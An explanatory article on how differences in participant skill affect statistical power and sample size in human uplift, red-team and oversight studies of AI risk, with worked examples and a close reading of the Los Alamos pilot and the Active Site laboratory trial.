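# Participant skill variance and statistical power in human studies of AI risk

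## What these studies measure and how participants differ

In human studies of AI risk, researchers observe people working with an AI system to judge what harm it could help someone do or how well people can oversee it. The three main kinds are uplift trials, red-team exercises and oversight experiments. In an uplift trial, researchers might give half of a group of novices a chatbot and the other half only the internet, then count how many in each half complete a laboratory task. In a red-team exercise, participants act as attackers. They might draft a plan for a hypothetical attack with a model's help, which experts then grade. In an oversight experiment, participants might check a model's answers, some of them wrong, while researchers count the errors they catch.

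Each of these studies scores people, and people differ widely in skill. When a study has few participants, these differences can hide a real effect of the AI system or, by chance, create the appearance of an effect that doesn't exist.

Uplift is the difference in what people achieve on a task between those with access to an AI system and a control arm without it, who usually have ordinary internet access. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer because the difference can be zero or negative. A red-team exercise that has a control arm and assigns people to it at random is in effect an uplift trial. Many red-team exercises have neither feature, and Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the structure needed to determine what the AI system caused.

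### Why developers and governments test people

Written tests used to settle part of the question easily, because a developer whose models scored below biology experts could argue that the models had little dangerous help to offer. That argument no longer holds. By 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, while the best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher in relative terms.

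A high score on such a test does not show what a novice could do with the model. The novice has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the laboratory work by hand. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the largest laboratory trial so far, compares the gap between test scores and practical ability to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving. Benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results, as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* pointed out in November 2026.

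Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) states that a more useful test should involve real people in something close to the feared scenario and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. This is why these studies usually include a control arm that works with the internet alone. Regulators have also taken up the method. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists human uplift studies alongside benchmarks and red teaming as ways to evaluate a model for serious risks.

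### Ten invented scores

Suppose ten people attempt a task without AI and score 20, 26, 34, 42, 48, 52, 58, 66, 74 and 80 out of 100. Their mean score is 50.

The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the mean of 50, add up the squares, divide by nine (one less than the number of people) and take the square root. The result is 20 points, so scores as far from the mean as 30 or 70 are common in this group.

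The standard error measures how much a group's mean would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people from the same population. It is smaller than the standard deviation because high and low scores within a group partly cancel out. For a group of five from this population, it is about 9 points, and halving it takes four times as many people. The difference between the means of two such groups has a larger standard error, about 12.6 points, because both means are uncertain.

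Suppose the ten people are split at random into two groups of five, and the first group gets an AI system that has no effect on their scores. One possible split puts the people who score 34, 52, 58, 66 and 80 in the AI group and those who score 20, 26, 42, 48 and 74 in the control group. The AI group averages 58 and the control group 42. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that the system had raised scores by more than a third.

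This draw is not unusual. Ten people can be divided into an AI group and a control group of five each in 252 ways. The group means differ by more than 10 points in either direction in 108 of these (43%), and by more than 20 points in 28 (11%).

An uneven split in skill can also hide a real effect. If the AI system adds 16 points to anyone's score and random assignment gives it to the five weaker participants, their mean rises from 42 to 58. The five stronger participants also average 58 without it, so the study finds no difference between the groups.

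Some studies have been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists an Anthropic trial of attack planning with groups of 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people in total, which it says gave no strong evidence either way. Other studies have been larger. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people running them, and the median sample was 110.

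### Where the spread comes from

At least four things pull participants' scores apart, and they call for different remedies.

Participants differ most obviously in subject skill, even in studies that recruit only novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Active Site trial, which admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Half of the 153 participants were still from biological fields, about a third were from other sciences and engineering, and the rest were from the humanities and elsewhere. General ability also matters. Among participants working with the internet alone, those with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test succeeded more often at growing cells in culture.

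Participants also differ in their skill at using AI, which spreads out scores only in the arm that has the AI. In the same trial, every participant received four hours of training with language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. Participants in the AI arm still used anywhere from almost no tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to 1.4 million, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices evidently didn't use all the help available. A trial therefore measures the model and its users together, as METR stresses, and its result can go out of date when either changes.

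Skilled users are harder to identify. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded with the cell cultures, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. These findings may not conflict, because amount of use is a crude measure of skill, and people who are stuck also type a lot. The quality of the questions probably matters more. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues returned to the Active Site transcripts in November 2026 and found, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that mid-2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models did. If newer models handle poor questions better, differences in question quality should cause less variation in participants' results.

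Results also depend on participants' motivation and how much time they are given. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that proper incentives may change participants' performance dramatically. Active Site paid participants by the hour over 39 four-hour sessions, with a bonus for completing the protocol, but 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Other studies allow far less time. Participants had up to two days for the plans in Anthropic's trials, and up to 13 hours for the longest problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A short limit makes success depend more on speed. Motivation also complicates the comparison between arms, since access to a chatbot may make people try harder. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, advises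 researchers to log working time and activity. Students paid by the hour are also, at best, a rough proxy for people motivated by a cause.

The remaining variation in scores comes from luck. A culture may die, a search may turn up the right page, a model may answer the same question well for one person and badly for another, or a participant may be assigned a strict grader instead of a lenient one. Two people with the same skill and motivation would therefore still score differently, as would one person on two different days. Repeated attempts average out some of this luck, and Active Site allowed unlimited attempts at each task. When a participant writes a plan once and an expert grades it once, none of the luck is averaged out.

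Researchers cannot tell from a single score how much each source contributed. The person who scored 80 in the invented example may be skilled or may have been lucky, and researchers could find out only by measuring the same person again.

### What randomisation does and does not do

Randomisation means letting chance decide who gets the AI system. Without it, people who already like and understand such tools would tend to choose the AI arm, and their results would be better for reasons unrelated to access. Statisticians call this bias. Recruiting more people does not remove it, because enthusiasts and sceptics would still differ in a larger sample.

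Randomisation removes bias in the sense that the gap due to skill averages exactly zero over all possible draws. The invented example has 252 draws, and each one that favours the AI group by 16 points is matched by another in which the same two sets of five people swap places and the control group leads by 16. But a study uses only one draw, and the typical draw in the example is still off by 12.6 points. This error is noise, and unlike bias, it shrinks as participants are added.

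Researchers can also shrink the gap that skill differences create between arms by using what they know about people beforehand. If the ten invented participants are put in neighbouring pairs (20 with 26, 34 with 42, and so on) and a coin toss splits each pair between the arms, skill can produce a gap of at most 6.4 points, compared with 32 under unrestricted assignment. The gain is smaller in practice because researchers don't know people's future scores, and it depends on having a pre-test that predicts performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring subject skill, familiarity with AI and motivation before assignment, and balancing the arms on the first two. Active Site balanced its arms only on whether people came in the morning or the afternoon, to manage laboratory space. Its arms were well matched on the characteristics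 it had recorded, as expected with 76 people in one and 77 in the other, but researchers with five people per arm could not rely on this.

### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the AI had no effect. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real effect, and a false negative is a non-significant result when there is one. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real, so a study with 80% power to detect an effect will miss it one time in five. Power is higher for larger effects, and the same study may be nearly certain to detect a huge effect but very unlikely to detect a modest one.

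A trial with two groups of five people and a standard deviation of 20 points has about 20% power to detect a true improvement of 16 points, so about four in five such trials would miss it. A trial that did detect it would probably overestimate it, because with so few people a difference generally has to approach 30 points to be statistically significant.

A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". It is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval runs from about −12 to +44 points for the useless AI system that seemed to add 16 points, and from about −28 to +28 for the good system that seemed to add nothing. Both intervals contain the true effect,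 but they are too wide to conclude much from either study.

In an uplift trial, a false negative can lead a developer to read "no significant difference" as "no danger" and release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. A false positive may delay a release or lead to filters that turn away legitimate scientists. Reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other unless the study has more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes lowering the significance threshold for new claims from 5% to 0.5%. This would protect well against false positives, but in the trial with two groups of five it would cut the chance of detecting the 16-point effect from one in five to well under one in ten.

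In oversight experiments, false reassurance can instead come from a false positive. Researchers hope to find that a new method helps people catch a model's errors, and a false positive makes the method seem to provide protection that it does not.

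## How skill differences set the number of participants needed

The trial with five people per group had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 16-point improvement. To raise that chance, researchers choose the power they want and calculate how many participants they need. This section explains that calculation for a parallel-group trial, in which each person works in only one condition.

### The sample-size formula

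Let σ be the standard deviation of individual scores, n the number of people in each arm and δ the true gain from the AI system. Each arm's mean score has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two means has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% threshold, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. When the AI system works, the results of repeated studies scatter around δ. For 80% of them to pass the 1.96 mark, δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gain must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula, with z_α for the 1.96 and z_β for the 0.84:

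n per arm = 2(z_α + z_β)²(σ/δ)²

The ratio δ/σ is the standardised effect size, d, so the formula comes to about 15.7/d² people per arm, and halving d quadruples the number needed. With the standard deviation of 20 points used earlier, detecting a gain of 10 points (d = 0.5) requires 63 people per arm, and detecting a gain of 4 points (d = 0.2) requires 393.

These figures are slightly too low because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same small sample. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give 64 and 394 from the exact calculation, which uses Student's t distribution. They advise using the exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30.

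Rearranged, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect at 80% power for a given n as √(15.7/n). With ten people per arm, this is about 1.25, or 1.32 with the t correction. A trial of this size could reliably detect an AI system's effect only if the system lifted the average participant above roughly nine in ten of the control arm. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.53 if they are split evenly between two arms.

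Stricter statistical standards require more participants. Raising power from 80% to 90% increases the number needed by about a third. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers without good prior evidence to plan for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4. Detecting an effect in that range requires 99 to 175 people per arm at the 5% significance threshold, and 167 to 296 at the 0.5% threshold, which the paper also recommends.

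Measuring an effect precisely can take more people than detecting it. With 63 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of d = 0.5 could reflect either a slight benefit or a large one. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that narrowing this margin to 0.20 takes 193 people per arm.

### Choosing the effect size and the spread

Researchers who overestimate the effect size may recruit too few participants to detect it. If they plan for d = 0.5 and the true effect is 0.3, their power is about 40%, so they will probably miss it. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They advise against taking the effect size from a pilot study, because pilots are too small to estimate it well.

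Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object that an effect large enough to matter may be larger than the true effect, and would instead use outside evidence to judge which effect sizes are plausible. The objection carries less weight in a safety trial, because the developer does not need to detect an uplift too small to change its decision about releasing a model. Choosing the smallest uplift worth detecting is difficult, however, because there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice, as Hong and colleagues point out.

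Naqvi and colleagues report that studies of teaching typically find effects of 0.7 to 1.0 when they compare a teaching method with no teaching, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods. An uplift trial whose control group can use the internet looks more like the second kind of comparison, which is a reason to plan for a small effect.

Skill differences enter the formula through σ. Suppose an AI system adds 10 points to anyone's score. In a mixed group with a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs 63 people per arm to detect the gain. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 14, it needs 31. The standardised effect, d, is 0.5 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, although the AI system helps everyone equally. Because d depends on the participants as well as the system, comparing it across studies can mislead. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers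 sometimes choose more uniform samples to reduce variance, which makes their results apply to fewer kinds of people.

The formula also assumes that scores are equally spread out in both arms, which may not hold when participants differ in skill at using AI. If the standard deviation is 25 points in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm, detecting a 10-point gain takes 81 people per arm, compared with 63 if it is 20 in both. Training everyone beforehand may reduce the number of extra participants needed.

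Dropouts also increase the number of people needed. If a sixth of participants drop out, a trial has to recruit 76 people per arm to finish with 63.

### Stable skill and task noise

The standard deviation mixes lasting differences between people with the luck of a single attempt. A’Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, separates the two by writing each score as the average for the person's group, plus that person's own stable deviation from it, plus a random deviation that changes with every measurement. The variance then has two parts:

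σ² = σₚ² + σₑ²

The total variance in scores is the sum of the between-person variance, σₚ², and task noise, σₑ². The intraclass correlation is the between-person share of that total, σₚ²/(σₚ² + σₑ²). A person's score on one task is a good measure of their skill if the correlation is 0.9, but mostly luck if it is 0.1.

Now suppose each participant does k similar tasks and researchers average the scores. A strong participant is strong on all of them, so averaging does nothing to the differences in skill. Good and bad luck partly cancel, and the variance of a person's average is

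σₚ² + σₑ²/k

With a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance is 400. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, skill and noise contribute 200 each. Averaging scores over four tasks per participant cuts the noise to 50 and the total to 250, so the trial needs 62.5% as many people as it would with one task each. Even unlimited tasks would only halve the number of participants, because the 200 from skill would remain.

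The table shows how many people per arm a trial needs to detect an improvement that would be d = 0.5 on a single task.

| Intraclass correlation | 1 task | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 63 | 37 | 28 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 32 |
| 0.85 | 63 | 59 | 57 | 56 | 54 |

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from the first few extra tasks. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* found the same pattern in data from a trial of patients with rheumatic diseases, where three measurements per patient cut the required sample by 21% and five cut it by 27%. An intraclass correlation of two thirds would produce almost exactly these reductions.

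Whether extra tasks are worthwhile depends on how much they cost compared with recruiting another person. A'Hern gives the best number of measurements per person as √((c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of recruiting a person, s is the cost of one measurement and ρ is the intraclass correlation. If recruiting and training a participant costs nine times as much as running one more task, and ρ is 0.5, the best number is three. There is little time to repeat a laboratory task that lasts for weeks, but a participant in an oversight experiment can judge dozens of answers in an afternoon.

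The calculation assumes that luck affects each task independently. A participant who is ill on the day of the study will do badly on every task, and a strict grader who marks all of one person's plans will lower all of that person's scores. Within the study these effects look like differences in skill, and adding more tasks on the same day or more plans for the same grader will not average them out. The choice of tasks also adds random variation, which matters most in oversight experiments, where researchers sample questions as well as people.

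Researchers can also go wrong by counting every task as a separate participant. Ten people doing five tasks each produce 50 scores, but these carry less information than scores from 50 people because each person's scores are correlated. Naqvi and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent people by dividing the number of scores by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's scores. If ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 50 scores are equivalent to about 17 people. Treating them as 50 people underestimates the standard error, so about 26% of trials of an AI system that has no effect will produce a significant result, instead of 5%. The usual remedy, which Hong and colleagues used, is to give each person a random effect, a term in the statistical model that lets each participant have their own average score.

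### Pass/fail outcomes and floor effects

Many uplift trials record only whether someone completed a task. The sample size then depends on the success rates in the control arm (p₁) and the AI arm (p₂):

n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Naqvi and colleagues give the example of a rise in success rate from 50% to 65%, which takes 167 people per arm to detect. They also warn against thinking in relative terms, because the absolute gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. Detecting a doubling from 2% therefore takes a much larger trial than detecting a doubling from 20%.

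| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,139 |

A low base rate is a problem because few AI systems will quadruple anyone's success rate. If one did, raising it from 5% to 20%, detecting the rise would take only 73 people per arm. That is fewer than for a rise from 50% to 65%, although both are 15 points. In the last three rows of the table, each trial would have about 59 to 68 successes in total. When success is rare, the number of successes determines how much we can learn from a trial, and the participants who fail add little information.

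When a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds in either arm, a study can miss a real gain in ability. This is called a floor effect. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, AI raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation, and people pass if they score above a fixed bar. Researchers who can record the underlying scores need 63 people per arm. If they record only pass or fail, they need 100 per arm when half the control arm passes, 214 when 5% passes, and nearly 600 when 1% passes. A very easy task causes the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, because nearly everyone passes without help.

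Researchers can partly avoid the floor effect by recording how far each person got. Someone who completes four of six steps has shown more ability than someone who never started, but both fail under pass/fail scoring. Hong and colleagues tracked intermediate steps after low completion rates weakened their main comparison. Partial progress is weaker evidence of risk than completion, since a person who stops at the fourth step has not completed the task.

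### Passing several tasks in a row

Dangerous projects usually have several stages, so a study may count only participants who pass every stage. The chance of passing them all depends on whether the same people tend to succeed at each stage.

If half of all participants pass each of three tasks, and success on one is unrelated to success on the others, 12.5% will pass all three (0.5³). If instead half the participants are skilled and pass each task 80% of the time, while the other half pass each task 20% of the time, the pass rate for each task is still 50%. But 51.2% of the skilled half (0.8³) and 0.8% of the rest (0.2³) pass all three, which is 26% of participants overall, more than twice as many as before. The overall rate is higher because four in five of those who pass the first task are skilled, so 68% of them pass the second.

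A planner can predict the success rate on each task correctly and still be wrong by a factor of two about how many people will finish all of them. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at two of the three core tasks when they planned their laboratory trial.

Correlated skill also changes the measured benefit of AI. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of passing each task. If the tasks are unrelated, completion of the whole workflow rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, a risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) of 1.7. In the group with two skill levels, it rises from 26% to 37.8%, a ratio of 1.5. The two cases need similar numbers of participants, about 265 and 241 per arm, because the higher completion rate and the smaller ratio nearly offset each other. A risk ratio for a whole workflow therefore depends on the participants'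 mix of skill as well as the help they got at each step.

### Exaggerated and wrong-sign results

As with the trial of five people per group, a significant result from a small study is usually an overestimate. Gelman and Carlin measure this problem by considering what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times with a realistic true effect, then looking only at the significant results. They calculate how often those results point in the wrong direction, which they call a Type S (sign) error, and how many times too large the results are on average, which they call the exaggeration ratio or Type M (magnitude) error.

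In a trial with ten people per arm and a true effect of d = 0.3 (6 points when the standard deviation is 20), the standard error of the difference is about 8.9 points. The difference must exceed 17.5 points in either direction to be significant, which happens in about 10% of such trials. The significant results are all at least 2.9 times the true effect in size, and about 3.6 times on average. About one in 25 of them has the wrong sign, so that an AI system that helps people appears to hinder them.

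These problems shrink quickly as power rises. Gelman and Carlin find that at 80% power, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average and wrong signs almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes serious below about 50% power, and wrong signs become a serious problem below about 10%.

Even a large sample can produce misleading significant results if the true effect is small. Gelman and Carlin examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, and other research on births suggests that the true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant estimate from this survey would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about one time in five.

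Lakens (2025) disputes the usefulness of these measures in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He argues that the idea of a sign error is incoherent and that researchers can learn about exaggeration more simply from the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant in a given study. Replying below the post, Gelman defends the calculations and recommends a design analysis before any study, but says he rarely uses Type S and M errors in his own work because he rarely selects results by significance. For the ten-person arms, both approaches lead to the same warning. The critical effect size is 17.5 points, so anyone who expects a gain of about 6 should distrust a significant result.

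Gelman's remark about selection also points to a remedy, which is to publish every estimate with its confidence interval. If researchers ran the small trial many times and published every result, the average would be close to the true 6 points. The exaggeration appears when they publish only significant results. Publishing everything is difficult in this field, however. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

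### Baseline skill tests and stratified randomisation

Extra tasks reduce noise but do not reduce differences in skill between participants. Researchers can reduce the effect of those differences by testing everyone's skill before assigning them to arms. They then fit a line that predicts the final score from the skill test, and compare how far people in each arm finished above or below their predictions. If each extra point on the skill test predicts half a point on the final task, and the AI arm happened to start 8 points ahead on the skill test, the adjustment would take 4 points off that arm's lead on the final task.

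If the skill test correlates with the outcome at r, it explains a share r² of the variance. This leaves a variance of σ²(1 − r²), so the required sample is also multiplied by 1 − r². A trial that needs 63 people per arm without a skill test needs 58 if r is 0.3, 48 if it is 0.5 and 33 if it is 0.7.

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 correlations between patients' answers before and after treatment in 20 health trials. The correlations averaged 0.50, which reduces the number of participants needed by a quarter, but they ranged from −0.13 to 0.91. These patients answered the same questionnaire each time, so a multiple-choice biology test may well be a weaker predictor of how participants perform in weeks of laboratory work.

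Walters and colleagues show that subtracting each person's first score from their last multiplies the required sample by 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the two scores. When r is below 0.5, this takes more people than ignoring the first score, and at r = 0.3 it takes 40% more. Subtraction removes the whole first score, including the part due to chance, while adjustment removes only the part that predicts the outcome.

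A good skill test can greatly increase the power of a small trial. *Dyslexia treatment studies* reports power calculations for a reading treatment with a true effect of 0.38. With 20 children per group, increasing the correlation between the tests before and after treatment from 0.60 to 0.90 raises power from about 30% to more than 75%. Higher power also reduces how much the significant results exaggerate the true effect.

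A perfect skill test would remove all of the skill variance, σₚ², but none of the noise. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it would halve the required sample, as would giving each participant unlimited tasks. Researchers can combine the two methods, because a skill test reduces skill variance and extra tasks reduce noise. In the example with 200 units of variance from skill and 200 from noise, a skill test with r = 0.5 removes 100 units of skill variance, and averaging four tasks removes 150 units of noise. This leaves 150 of the original 400 units, so the trial needs 24 people per arm instead of 63. The saving is smaller if AI lets weak participants catch up, because earlier skill then predicts performance less well in the AI arm. Testing the same person with and without AI removes stable skill from the comparison more directly, but introduces other complications.

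In stratified randomisation, researchers use skill test scores to sort people into bands, or strata, such as high and low scorers, and then split each stratum evenly between the arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 people. It also recommends assigning people within each stratum in small blocks, with equal numbers for each arm in every block.

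Stratifying by skill prevents a lopsided split between the arms, but researchers still need to adjust for skill in the analysis. If they don't, the standard error will be too large and the confidence interval too wide, so they will miss effects that they could have detected. *Adjusting for multiple prognostic factors in the analysis of randomised trials* explains that the false-positive rate is correct only if the analysis includes the factors used for balancing.

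Adjusting for a trait without also stratifying on it loses little power. *The randomization-induced risk of a trial failing to attain its target power* considers a trial of 40 people designed for 80% power. If a yes/no trait splits 7 to 13 between the arms and researchers adjust for it, power falls to 77%. A split of 6 to 14 lowers it to 74%. Stratifying on the trait would have saved those few points, a small gain compared with adjusting for a good skill test, which can halve the number of participants needed.

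Replacing the skill score with strata also loses information. Dividing people into a top and bottom half treats someone just above the middle the same as the best person in the study. If the skill test correlates 0.7 with the outcome, a trial needs 44 people per arm when researchers adjust for which half each person is in, compared with 33 when they adjust for the full score. Researchers can stratify by half and still use the full score in the analysis.

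In either case, researchers should choose the adjustment before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several and keep the one that gives the answer they prefer. They also have to give the test before assigning participants to groups, so that access to AI cannot affect the scores. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*, likewise defines adjustment in terms of information collected before randomisation.

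Very small trials have too few people to stratify on several factors. With two arms of ten, dividing participants by high or low subject skill and by high or low familiarity with AI gives four strata of about five people each, and five people cannot be split evenly between the arms. A third factor would leave two or three people in each stratum. Researchers would do better to stratify on the single factor that best predicts performance.

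## Randomised trials in a physical laboratory

Two randomised trials with detailed published results have tested whether a language model helps novices do laboratory work. One was a pilot with five people per arm at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The other, the Active Site trial, was fifteen times larger but still too small to settle its main question. In both, one arm could use a language model and the internet, and the control arm could use only the internet.

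### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Anyone who failed could try once more.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished all three days, compared with one of the five controls. Fisher's exact test suits samples this small. It treats the total number of successes as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would split them at least this unevenly between the two groups.

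Here, four of the ten people succeeded, and there are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. In 50 of these (10 × 5), three come from the AI arm and one from the control arm. In another five, all four come from the AI arm. Chance would therefore give the AI arm three or more of the four successes in 55 of 210 cases, or 26%. This is the P value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the AI has no effect. It is one-sided because it counts only splits that favour the AI arm. Including the equally uneven splits that favour the control arm doubles it to 52%.

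With one success among the controls, the difference would have been significant only if the AI arm had five successes out of five. If the true success rates were 20% in the control arm and 60% in the AI arm, a trial of this size would reach significance about 14% of the time.

Individual participants' results weaken the comparison further. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, but it was not detected for one of the three people in the AI arm who finished on the first attempt. By this definition, two of five people in the AI arm succeeded on the first attempt, against one of five in the other arm, with a one-sided P value of 0.5.

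The control arm's total after two attempts is also unclear. The text reports that one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but then gives the total as three of five. The individual results show three controls finishing every stage and two with confirmed protein, so the two totals may refer to different measures. In the AI arm, four people finished every stage and three had confirmed protein, one more than the control arm on each measure.

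Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to write another prompt. They may therefore have given control participants the help that AI would otherwise have given, which would shrink the gap between the arms. Weaker participants probably received more help, which would hide differences in skill. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the completion rates and consider close observation of how people use AI more valuable than significance tests.

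For future trials, they recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. They also recommend a task that few or no controls can complete. Such a task works well if people almost never succeed without the AI system and often succeed with it, since a trial can detect a rise from 0% to 40% with fewer than 20 people per arm. If the AI system helps only modestly, the trial will have a floor effect, as the Active Site trial did.

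### The design of the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They gave 77 of the 153 novices access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. The 76 controls had internet access with AI tools blocked. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to the AI arm about two weeks before the trial ended.

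Participants had five tasks, starting with micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (using a harmless virus). The last task was RNA quantification (measuring how much of a genetic material a sample contains). The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and nobody helped participants who got stuck. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production.

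Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm each came from, but participants knew their own arm. Four controls admitted using AI during the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

### The main result

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the single primary outcome. The table shows how many people in each arm succeeded, with one-sided P values.

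| Outcome | Control arm (76) | AI arm (77) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Micropipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
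| RNA quantification | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

The AI arm did slightly worse on the primary outcome, but the interval is wide enough to include both AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it. Active Site pointed out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

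With five completions in the control arm, a significant result would have required at least 13 in the AI arm. That is a completion rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the control rate.

Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests throughout because their hypothesis was that AI would help. A one-sided test at 5% needs a gap of only 1.645 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 needed for the usual two-sided test, but it cannot produce a significant result when AI makes people perform worse. They had registered a test based on the normal approximation, but replaced it with Fisher's exact test when they saw how few people were succeeding, before they knew which arm anyone was in.

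### How the researchers arrived at 75 people per arm

Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed. They based their sample size on simulations from pilot work, which predicted the following success rates.

| Task | Controls, predicted | Controls, actual | AI arm, predicted | AI arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
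| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. If the two success rates are p and q and the correlation is ρ, the chance of passing both tasks is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For controls, the first term is 0.53 × 0.42 = 0.223 and the second is 0.40 × 0.246 = 0.099, so 32.1% should pass both tasks. The plan treated cloning as independent of these two tasks, so multiplying 32.1% by the cloning success rate of 58.5% gives 18.8% for all three, as Hong and colleagues state.

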